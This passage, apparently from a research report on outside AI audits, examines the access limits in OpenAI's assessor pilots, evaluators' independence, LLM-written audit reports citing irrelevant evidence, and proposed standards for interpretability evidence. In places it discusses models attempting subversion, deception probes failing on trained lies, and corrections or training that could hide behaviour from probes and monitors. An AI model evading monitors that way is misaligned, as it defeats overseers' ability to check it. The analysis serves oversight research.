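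These terms are better than the earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before it was published. In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI has also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This is reasonable if the delay has a fixed end.

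Transluce can't publish any results about models OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. This restriction weakens its report more than any other. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests work on the released models but miss deception in an internal one, the public will read only about the released models.

Goodfire's agreement matters most for interpretability because it is the only one of the four whose main task is analysing model internals. It is also the least like an audit. OpenAI says Goodfire's work is primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Even if Goodfire's research at OpenAI is excellent, an auditor who wanted to cite it would have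 to repeat the analysis with the same access.

### Employee-like access and independence

None of these agreements gives an assessor the same access as an employee, and Transluce says so about its own. METR had published a more ambitious proposal in October. According to the magazine Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, METR proposed experiments with access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions, including training code and simulation tools. METR also proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour and an analysis of internal incidents. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed assessment, which covers one training run, is less expansive.

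Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. The article also reports that if an employee who isn't on OpenAI's list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule could discourage the people an auditor most needs to hear from. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been its technical contact for two outside evaluators. Korbak called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning.

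OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. These are fair answers to the complaint that the pilots are small, but they don't address Mowshowitz's objection that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That check is the central task of a compliance audit, and it depends more on records, messages and interviews than on model internals.

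Anthropic's arrangement gives evaluators close access but raises a question about their independence. In mid-September it announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, the two companies' press releases didn't address the possible conflict of interest, and Anthropic didn't respond to a request for comment. Even an evaluator with full access might be reluctant to publish findings that harm a valuable business partner.

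Evaluators who take no fee can still depend on developers. Transluce isn't accepting payment for its pilot, and METR accepts none for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies have provided access and tokens. METR has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies, and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the assurance consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have had some contact with the industry. Disclosing such ties at least lets readers take them into account.

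Developers also decide how much time outside evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release and received four. It noted that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, describes at least 20 as often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power and wants the law to require outside evaluations. The EU's AI Office can demand access under Article 92 only in particular circumstances, so most outside evaluators still depend on an invitation from the developer.

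GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which Casper co-wrote, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The pilots at OpenAI are much shorter, although OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. An opinion column in the Financial Express notes that Anthropic's chief executive has called for evaluators to publish key findings without editorial control. The column proposes that an independent security expert decide what is too dangerous to publish, while the evaluator's conclusion and any serious disagreement stay on the record. This would take the decision away from the company without exposing its weaknesses to attackers.

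No assessor could have been expected to reach a conclusion by early December, since Transluce's six weeks had barely begun. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), from the minor outlet EconoTimes, reports that researchers at Nightingale said the access limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding. This is plausible because one of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Apollo can't establish that from the periods and models it is allowed to examine if an attempt could have happened in others.

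### When a language model writes the report

An auditor with good access can still write a bad report, especially when there is too much evidence for people to read. Yoo tested what a language model does with internal evidence when it drafts the report. The experiment, presented at a workshop in July 2026, used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and 60 passages from AI laws and policies. For each passage, the model had to identify the issues, cite its evidence and record its uncertainty.

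Yoo kept the passage and the instructions fixed and supplied ten kinds of evidence, which produced 600 reports. One kind, surface evidence, was a summary, selected quotations from the passage and notes on possible issues. Another, internal evidence, described what happened inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. It combined SAE features, middle-layer activations translated into words, the effects of steering and plain-language guesses about what the activations meant. A third kind contained both. Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5, against briefs written before anyone had seen the reports.

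| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports with internal evidence contained 10.13 citations on average, compared with 3.87 in reports with surface evidence. They looked better supported but tied their claims to the passage less well. Part of the difference in citations arose because the internal package had six times as many entries as the surface package.

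Grounding may have fallen because the internal package lacked the selected quotations, which make it easy to connect a claim to the text. When the writer had both packages, grounding was almost the same as with surface evidence alone, and usefulness rose slightly. Internal evidence was therefore a poor substitute for the quotations, but adding it to them wasn't clearly harmful. The misuse scores are also hard to compare, because reviewers were asked partly about irrelevant internal evidence, and a report with no internal evidence could hardly score badly.

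Yoo's most worrying result comes from a control in which the writer received internal evidence from a different passage without being told. It cited this evidence 9.65 times per report, almost as often as it cited evidence from the correct passage. Of the 60 reports, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The writer could get the right answer by reading the passage and then attach unrelated references.

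The writer seems to have chosen evidence because it was easy to read. When given the right internal evidence, it cited 93 per cent of the available SAE entries but only 3 per cent of the steering results. When given evidence from the wrong passage, it cited 96 per cent of the SAE entries. Yoo also used activation patching to look for places in Gemma that affected its answers to simple questions about the force of a rule and about who holds authority. For the questions about force, two layers had a modest effect at the last token, but the effect disappeared when the prompt was reworded. For the questions about authority, no layer passed the test. The causal test therefore supported much less than the readable labels suggested.

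These results don't measure the value of interpretability in an audit of a model. A law's requirements are written in its text, and the activations of a small model reading that text are at best a hint about them. In an audit of the lending assistant, the activations would be evidence about the system being audited. But no passage would contain the right answer, so a report writer that relied on irrelevant evidence could also reach the wrong conclusion. The report writer here had only 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might have noticed the mismatch.

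Assurance standards require evidence to be sufficient in amount and appropriate, meaning relevant and reliable. Ten citations to features of last year's lending assistant might look sufficient, but they are not relevant to this year's. An audit firm could use Yoo's control to check its drafts by giving the report writer evidence from another model. If the conclusions and their stated confidence hardly change, the original evidence wasn't supporting them.

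More capable AI agents also make mistakes with evidence. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI's agents and spent a total of six days on site. According to their report, as quoted in Mother Jones, there was so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than those of human researchers. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

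The researchers knew about this problem and disclosed it, so it doesn't make the investigation's findings wrong. It does connect the two halves of premise 5, because an auditor with six days and more records than three people can read has to trust agents and has little time to check their work. Apollo's four months at OpenAI should give its researchers more time to trace important claims to the original records, if OpenAI lets them see those records.

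## Proposed standards for interpretability evidence

Even with full access to a model and plenty of time, an auditor needs a rule for deciding when an interpretability finding is good enough to cite, and the rule is useful only if a finding can fail it. Standards bodies have mostly defined terms and listed what companies should disclose, while researchers have proposed stricter rules. To compare these approaches, suppose the bank files the statement "the model does not use ethnicity in lending advice" and supports it partly with interpretability results.

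### Documents from the standards bodies

ISO and the IEC, its partner for electrical standards, published two relevant documents in 2025. ISO/IEC TS 6254 describes what different people may want from an explanation of a machine-learning system and which methods can provide it. ISO/IEC 12792 classifies the information that makes an AI system transparent. The bank could use them to choose a method and organise its documentation, but neither sets a minimum score for faithfulness.

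IEEE 7001 (2021), a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems from the engineers' association IEEE, comes closer to a pass-or-fail test. It defines levels of transparency for several groups, including users and accident investigators. At one level, a system must explain its most recent action when a user asks. A lending assistant without this function would fail at that level. An assistant that gives a fluent but invented reason is harder to fail, because the standard calls for honest information but sets no measured threshold for whether the reason matches the computation.

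*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), from the US standards institute NIST, includes a principle of explanation accuracy, under which an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for an output or the process behind it. This is essentially faithfulness, but NIST set no threshold for meeting it. NIST's AI risk management framework is voluntary and lets each organisation decide how to explain and validate its models.

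The European standards could matter more to the bank because they have legal effect. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them at the European Commission's request, and one draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Authorities presume that a provider who follows a standard complies with the matching parts of the AI Act, but only once the standard is finished and the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Verma and colleagues warned in 2025 that the process would take even longer, and the delay helped postpone the high-risk duties. A standard could settle how faithful an explanation must be under Articles 13 and 14, but its drafters would first need a measure of faithfulness that experts accept.

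### Mahale's filing protocol

Mahale proposes a protocol based on how far analysts agree. Before filing a statement about a model's internals, a company would take five steps:

1. List the analytic choices that a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each option.
2. Publish the code that turns an analysis into a statement. The code must always give the same output for the same analysis, so it can't be a language model.
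3. Run the analyses and calculate the modal share and the flip rate.
4. File only if the modal share reaches the required level, for example 80 per cent.
5. Report both figures, the share of analyses that produced no statement under each option, and a breakdown of any pooled result.

Mahale thinks the protocol is practical because the company does nearly all the work and the regulator doesn't have to decide which analysis is correct. But the protocol also gives a lot of influence to whoever lists the choices. Suppose four of ten analyses lead to the most common statement. Adding 20 near-copies of those four would raise its share from 40 per cent to 80 per cent (24 out of 30). Mahale avoided such duplicates in the experiment on GPT-2, but the protocol has no rule against them. It would be safer for an auditor or standards body to set the list.

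Analysts can also agree on a statement that contains nothing true about the model. In one of Mahale's controls, randomly chosen circuits with 1,000 or more connections all produced the same statement, because circuits of that size touch every component the statement could refer to. These circuits would pass at any tolerance, although they reveal nothing about how the model does the task. A statement vague enough to fit every analysis would pass too. The auditor should therefore check how often random circuits lead to the same statement, and disregard agreement that chance alone would produce. Mahale made this comparison in the experiment but didn't include it in the five steps.

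The bank's statement raises a further problem because it claims that something is absent. About half of Mahale's analyses found no circuit that met the threshold, and Mahale left these out of the count. Suppose the bank runs 100 analyses, of which 52 find no circuit for ethnicity, 30 find one that has no effect on decisions, and 18 find one that does. If the bank leaves out the 52, only 30 of the remaining 48 analyses (62.5 per cent) support its statement, and it can't file. If it counts the 52 as support, the share is 82 per cent and it can file. The protocol has no rule for this case. A sensible rule would count failed searches only if the same methods usually find such a circuit in a model known to have one.

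The result could also depend on which intervention strengths are on the list of choices. An analyst who relied on Tripathy and Buckmann's strong steering would say that Gemma 3 uses ethnicity, while one who relied on their test with matched names would say that it doesn't. Before applying the protocol, someone would have to decide which test matches the meaning of "use" in the statement.

### Requirements that start with the claim

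*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that mechanistic auditing must satisfy eight requirements covering the process from defining a claim to correcting the model. Under this proposal, domain experts define the safety property, and technical auditors locate and validate the circuits involved. The audit must then translate the explanation into terms the experts understand, estimate how much it covers, and verify that any correction lasts and has acceptable side effects.

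According to the paper, current methods don't meet two critical requirements. They can't locate circuits automatically at scale or translate findings faithfully into domain concepts with measured coverage. By this standard, nobody can yet complete a mechanistic audit of a large model.

The requirements would still improve the bank's filing. Before any engineer searched for a circuit, a specialist in discrimination law would have to decide whether "use ethnicity" includes using counties whose residents are mostly from one group. The estimate of coverage would also prevent the bank from presenting a partial explanation as complete. If a circuit accounts for 70 per cent of the difference between the scores for "approve" and "deny", ethnicity could still have an effect through the other 30 per cent.

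*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) describes more concrete tests for a similar process. This research agenda proposes a system in which an expert, such as a doctor, asks about a model's decision in ordinary language, an AI agent investigates the model's internals, and the expert can order a correction. One test checks the labels that analysts give to components. A component that seems to detect a patient's age may instead detect medical risk in general, so the agent would test it on a young patient with many risk factors and an old patient with few.

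An auditor could test the lending assistant in the same way. A component that is active on typically Black names might be responding to names that are rare in the training data. Testing it on rare White names and common Black names would show whether it responds to ethnicity or rarity. The label "ethnicity" could fail this test even if the bank's engineers all agreed on it.

Barez also proposes to measure whether an explanation helps experts find known errors, compared with having no explanation or the model's own account of its reasoning. An explanation would score lower if it led experts to reject correct predictions. An unfaithful explanation might draw attention to an error by luck, so Barez adds a test of faithfulness in which someone changes the factor that the explanation identifies as important and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

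The method for correcting a model is less convincing. In Barez's example, a doctor wants to remove the influence of hair colour on advice about surgery. A second model, the investigator, processes the first model's activations and outputs whether hair colour is influencing the decision. The system changes the first model's weights so that the investigator outputs "No", then runs the investigator with the same question on test cases to confirm that the correction worked.

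Correcting the model in this way optimises it for the test that is then used as proof. The correction might remove the influence of hair colour, or it might only make that influence unreadable to the investigator. Barez also wants to check for side effects and whether corrections generalise, which would help if those checks don't depend on the investigator. If the bank corrected its assistant in this way, the auditor should change the names on applications and see whether the decisions change.

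### A pilot with fixed thresholds

Seth and Sankarapu want outside evaluators to reproduce evidence from inside a model, under the voluntary arrangements that already give these evaluators access before release. Their pilot has six elements.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1: claim | "The model reliably does X in context C", where the verifier can test X on cases the developer hasn't seen |
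| P2: evidence | A probe, an activation-patching result and a comparison from before and after safety training, alongside behavioural statistics |
| P3: thresholds | A probe AUROC of at least 0.95, an ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations of the refusal rate, and a positive change during training |
| P4: reproduction | The verifier repeats the analyses in a secure enclave, using the developer's published code |
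| P5: budget | A limit on computation, such as one day on a single H100 chip |
| P6: publication | The verifier publishes the result even if the evidence fails to reproduce |

In the proposal's example, the developer claims that a model refuses to give detailed help with making biological weapons. The verifier or another independent body sets the minimum thresholds, and the developer can agree only to stricter ones. This rule and the duty to publish failures make it hard for a developer to negotiate an easy test or hide a bad result.

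The thresholds have a weak basis. Seth and Sankarapu took the figure of 0.95 from published results for deception probes. The best known of these probes later did little better than chance at detecting lies that models had been trained to tell. Nobody has shown that models whose refusal probes score above 0.95 refuse more reliably.

The ablation threshold depends on how the verifier groups the prompts, which P3 doesn't specify. If a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests, the refusal rate in random batches of 100 has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the ablation test is passed if disabling a component lowers the rate by 2.1 points. In batches of 10,000 prompts, a fall of 0.2 points would be enough.

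Reproduction under P4 also tests less than Mahale's protocol. A verifier who runs the developer's code can discover wrong numbers or missing files, but an analyst who chose other defensible settings might still reach a different conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu rely on three types of evidence to make up for the weaknesses of any one method. But the comparison before and after training tests for the same probe direction or circuit as the other two, so choosing the wrong one could affect all three.

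The pilot doesn't suit the claims that led Seth and Sankarapu to propose it, which are claims that a model lacks some property. P1 requires a property that the verifier can check on held-out cases, and behavioural tests can already settle much of any claim about such a property. A developer who claims that its model has no hidden objective would first have to restate the claim in terms of something the verifier can observe, which is the original difficulty.

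The statement about ethnicity may not need the pilot. If the bank means that applicants with matching finances get the same decision, the matched applications are enough evidence, even under Seth and Sankarapu's classification.

If the bank means that ethnicity has no effect inside the model, minimum thresholds for probe accuracy and ablation effect are the wrong standard. An accurate probe would show that the model contains information about ethnicity, and a large ablation effect would suggest that the model uses it. The bank would need a maximum instead, such as a limit on how much decisions may change when an analyst removes the ethnicity signal. It would also have to show that the same test detects an effect in a copy of the assistant trained to use ethnicity.

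Developers can optimise for any published threshold. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company could train a model to have a neat, easily probed representation that plays no part in its decisions. Mahale cites work by Hsia and colleagues showing that two common scores for explanations, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can rise without any change in the predictions or the explanations.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria instead of validating methods the company has preselected, and to protect the criteria against gaming. If every auditor used their own metrics and criteria, results would be hard to compare. Under a standard, the type of test and the pass mark could be public while the test cases stayed secret. For the lending assistant, the auditor would choose the names and write the applications only after the bank had frozen the model version.

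### Guidelines that researchers keep revising

Lan and colleagues propose standardising good practice more gradually, through an open platform where interpretability researchers post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results that don't fit into papers. Researchers would turn what they learn into guidelines and keep revising them, and professional auditors could adopt the guidelines that experts support. Auditors would report greater uncertainty about the claims of a study that doesn't follow a guideline, but wouldn't necessarily fail it.

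One draft procedure for auditing an activation-patching study has ten steps. The auditor defines the behaviour and the hypotheses, collects the code and data, and checks the prompts, the altered prompts and the metric. The auditor then confirms that the patches match the causal claim, establishes baselines, reproduces some of the results, varies the settings, and documents the limitations.

Lan and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short patient descriptions. The study does well until the auditors notice that it measures success only by the probability of the answer "urgent". When they recalculate the results using the difference between the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that seemed important turn out to have little effect or a negative one.

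For example, suppose the model gives "urgent" and "non-urgent" a probability of 30 per cent each, with the rest going to other words. Patching a component raises both to 40 per cent. "Urgent" has become more probable, but it is still only as probable as "non-urgent". Measuring only the probability of "approve" could mislead the bank in the same way, so its auditor should also compare it with the probability of "deny".

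The choice of metric is easier here than in many studies because there are two possible decisions. Miller and colleagues often found that no option was clearly correct. In such cases, a community can't write a firm rule, but it can require analysts to try several options and report the results that count against their claim.

Lan and colleagues cite two precedents from other sciences. MIAME (2001) lists the minimum information that biologists should report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once, so that others can interpret and reproduce the results. GRADE is a method for rating how certain a body of medical evidence is.

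A rule modelled on MIAME would require the bank to disclose the model version, the list of names, the prompts, the interventions, the thresholds and the code. That would expose many careless analyses, but a fully documented analysis can still be wrong. A rule modelled on GRADE would address that risk more directly. Under GRADE, medical reviewers lower their rating of the evidence when studies conflict or when the patients studied differ from those the decision concerns. An auditor could lower the rating when analyses of the lending assistant conflict, or when the evidence comes from another model or language. But GRADE relies on broad agreement about which study designs are stronger, and interpretability researchers have no comparable agreement.

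Some researchers object that any standard set now would entrench weak methods. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as activation patching and steering will last even if particular tools don't, and that early drafts will reveal where experts disagree. Their reply seems right for a rule such as "test the method on a randomised model", but it is less convincing for a rule that names a tool, because a better version of the tool can overturn a poor result, as happened with honesty steering. It would be safer to standardise disclosure and error measurement first, and to set an expiry date on any rule that requires or forbids a particular method.

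A checklist can also give false confidence. *Auditing of AI* (2024) says workplace safety audits may turn into box-ticking and create a false sense of security that makes accidents more likely. Sengupta and colleagues have a similar worry about "explanation theater", compelling accounts of a model that fail under scrutiny. Lan and colleagues say that passing their guidelines doesn't prove a study correct, but a supervisor with hundreds of filings to read may still treat a completed checklist as proof.

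Some checklist items are harder to satisfy with paperwork because they require the auditor to try to disprove the finding. Lan and colleagues cite research in which automated labelling produced seemingly meaningful features in models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The auditor could run the bank's labelling software on such a model. If the software also labels a feature "ethnicity" there, the label on the bank's own feature is very weak evidence.

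### Uncertainty reports and benchmarks

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, provides a basis for reporting errors more precisely. As Mahale describes it, the paper treats an interpretability result as a statistical estimate and analyses its variance. A standard built on this idea would require an analyst to repeat the analysis on resampled data and file a range instead of one number. The auditor could recompute the range, and the claim would fail if the range included values inconsistent with it.

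Suppose the bank patches activations between 1,500 matched applications and measures the change in the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny". The average effect is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.5. The 95 per cent confidence interval is

$$0.01 \pm 1.96 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1500}},$$

or about −0.015 to 0.035. If the standard allows an average effect of up to 0.05 in either direction, the bank passes. With only 100 pairs and the same average, the interval would run from about −0.09 to 0.11, and the bank would fail because the test couldn't rule out a larger effect. This rule prevents a company from supporting a claim of absence with a test too small to find anything. The bank would also have to report how many decisions changed, because effects in opposite directions can cancel in an average.

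The interval covers only the sources of error that the analyst varied. In Mahale's experiment, the metric mattered far more than the sample of prompts. If the bank resampled its applications but used one metric throughout, it could report a narrow interval and miss most of the disagreement between analysts.

Benchmarks test whether a method finds the right answer when researchers know it or can at least score the answers consistently. Lan and colleagues recommend two, MIB and InterpBench. MIB provides standard tasks, datasets and metrics for locating circuits and the internal representations of particular variables. It keeps some test data private, which makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark. InterpBench consists of 86 partly artificial models with known circuits, so researchers can check whether a method recovers the actual mechanism.

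A method that does badly on these benchmarks is a poor choice for an audit. Sengupta and colleagues report that attribution methods often outperformed SAE features on MIB, so the bank would have to justify relying on SAEs to locate a circuit. But a good score is evidence about the method, not about the lending assistant.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer divides the main claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, and a reviewer looks for steps that the evidence doesn't support. A safety case doesn't need a single pass mark. It fails if an essential step fails and nothing else supports the conclusion. Seth and Sankarapu think evidence from a model's internals should fit into this framework.

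The bank's case might rest on four smaller claims: that matched applicants receive the same decisions, that the assistant doesn't use other information as a substitute for ethnicity, that customers use the tested version, and that the results hold in every language the bank offers. Most of the evidence would come from matched applications, group outcomes, hashes and logs. For the second claim, interpretability could help the auditor find a substitute that nobody had thought to test.

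This structure lets the reviewer remove the interpretability evidence and check whether the conclusion still holds. If it does, the bank can present that evidence as additional support. If it doesn't, the reviewer knows which experiment to examine most closely. A standard could also add Yoo's control by requiring the bank to show that its conclusion changes when someone substitutes internal evidence from a different case.

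Safety cases rely more heavily on the reviewer's judgement than fixed thresholds do. Verma and colleagues warn that firms acting as both auditors and consultants have a serious conflict of interest. A firm that helped the bank write its safety case shouldn't also decide whether the argument is good enough.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Type of claim | Access needed | How it reports errors | Languages and model families |
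|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahale's protocol | Statement derived from a circuit | Weights and activations | Modal share, flip rate and discarded analyses | Tested on one English task and one model; replication on a second family planned |
| *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* | Safety property defined by experts | Model internals, and the right to alter them for corrections | Estimates of coverage and checks for side effects | Would depend on the property the experts define |
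| Seth and Sankarapu's pilot | Behaviour in a stated context | Weights and earlier training versions, in an enclave | Fixed thresholds and published failures | No separate thresholds by language or family |
| Lan and colleagues' guidelines | Any finding about model internals | The study's model, code and data | Controls, varied settings and negative results | Varied prompts and shifted data, which could include other languages |
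| Uncertainty reports | Any measured internal effect | Enough to repeat the analysis | Confidence intervals | Covered only if the analyst samples from them |
| MIB and InterpBench | How well a method works | None to the audited model | Scores on shared tasks | Results apply to the benchmark's tasks and models |
| Safety cases | A system's safety in a stated use | Depends on the evidence | Reviewers' objections and the weak steps they find | Can be separate claims within the case |

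The last column is the least developed. Seth and Sankarapu note that most of the outside evaluators they would rely on are based in the United States and the United Kingdom, and they call for more institutions from the countries whose rules are at issue. The filing would also need separate error figures for each language, and it should expire when the model changes unless the auditor has tested how well the evidence applies to the new version.

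To meet these demands, the bank would have to make a narrower claim than "the model does not use ethnicity in lending advice". It might instead report that, in English mortgage applications to a named version of the assistant, changing names between two listed ethnic groups changed fewer than 1 per cent of decisions. It could add that removing the ethnicity signal its analysts located changed the average approval score by less than 0.05, and that the same analysis found the signal in 19 of 20 copies trained to use ethnicity. An auditor could check each part separately and identify any that failed.
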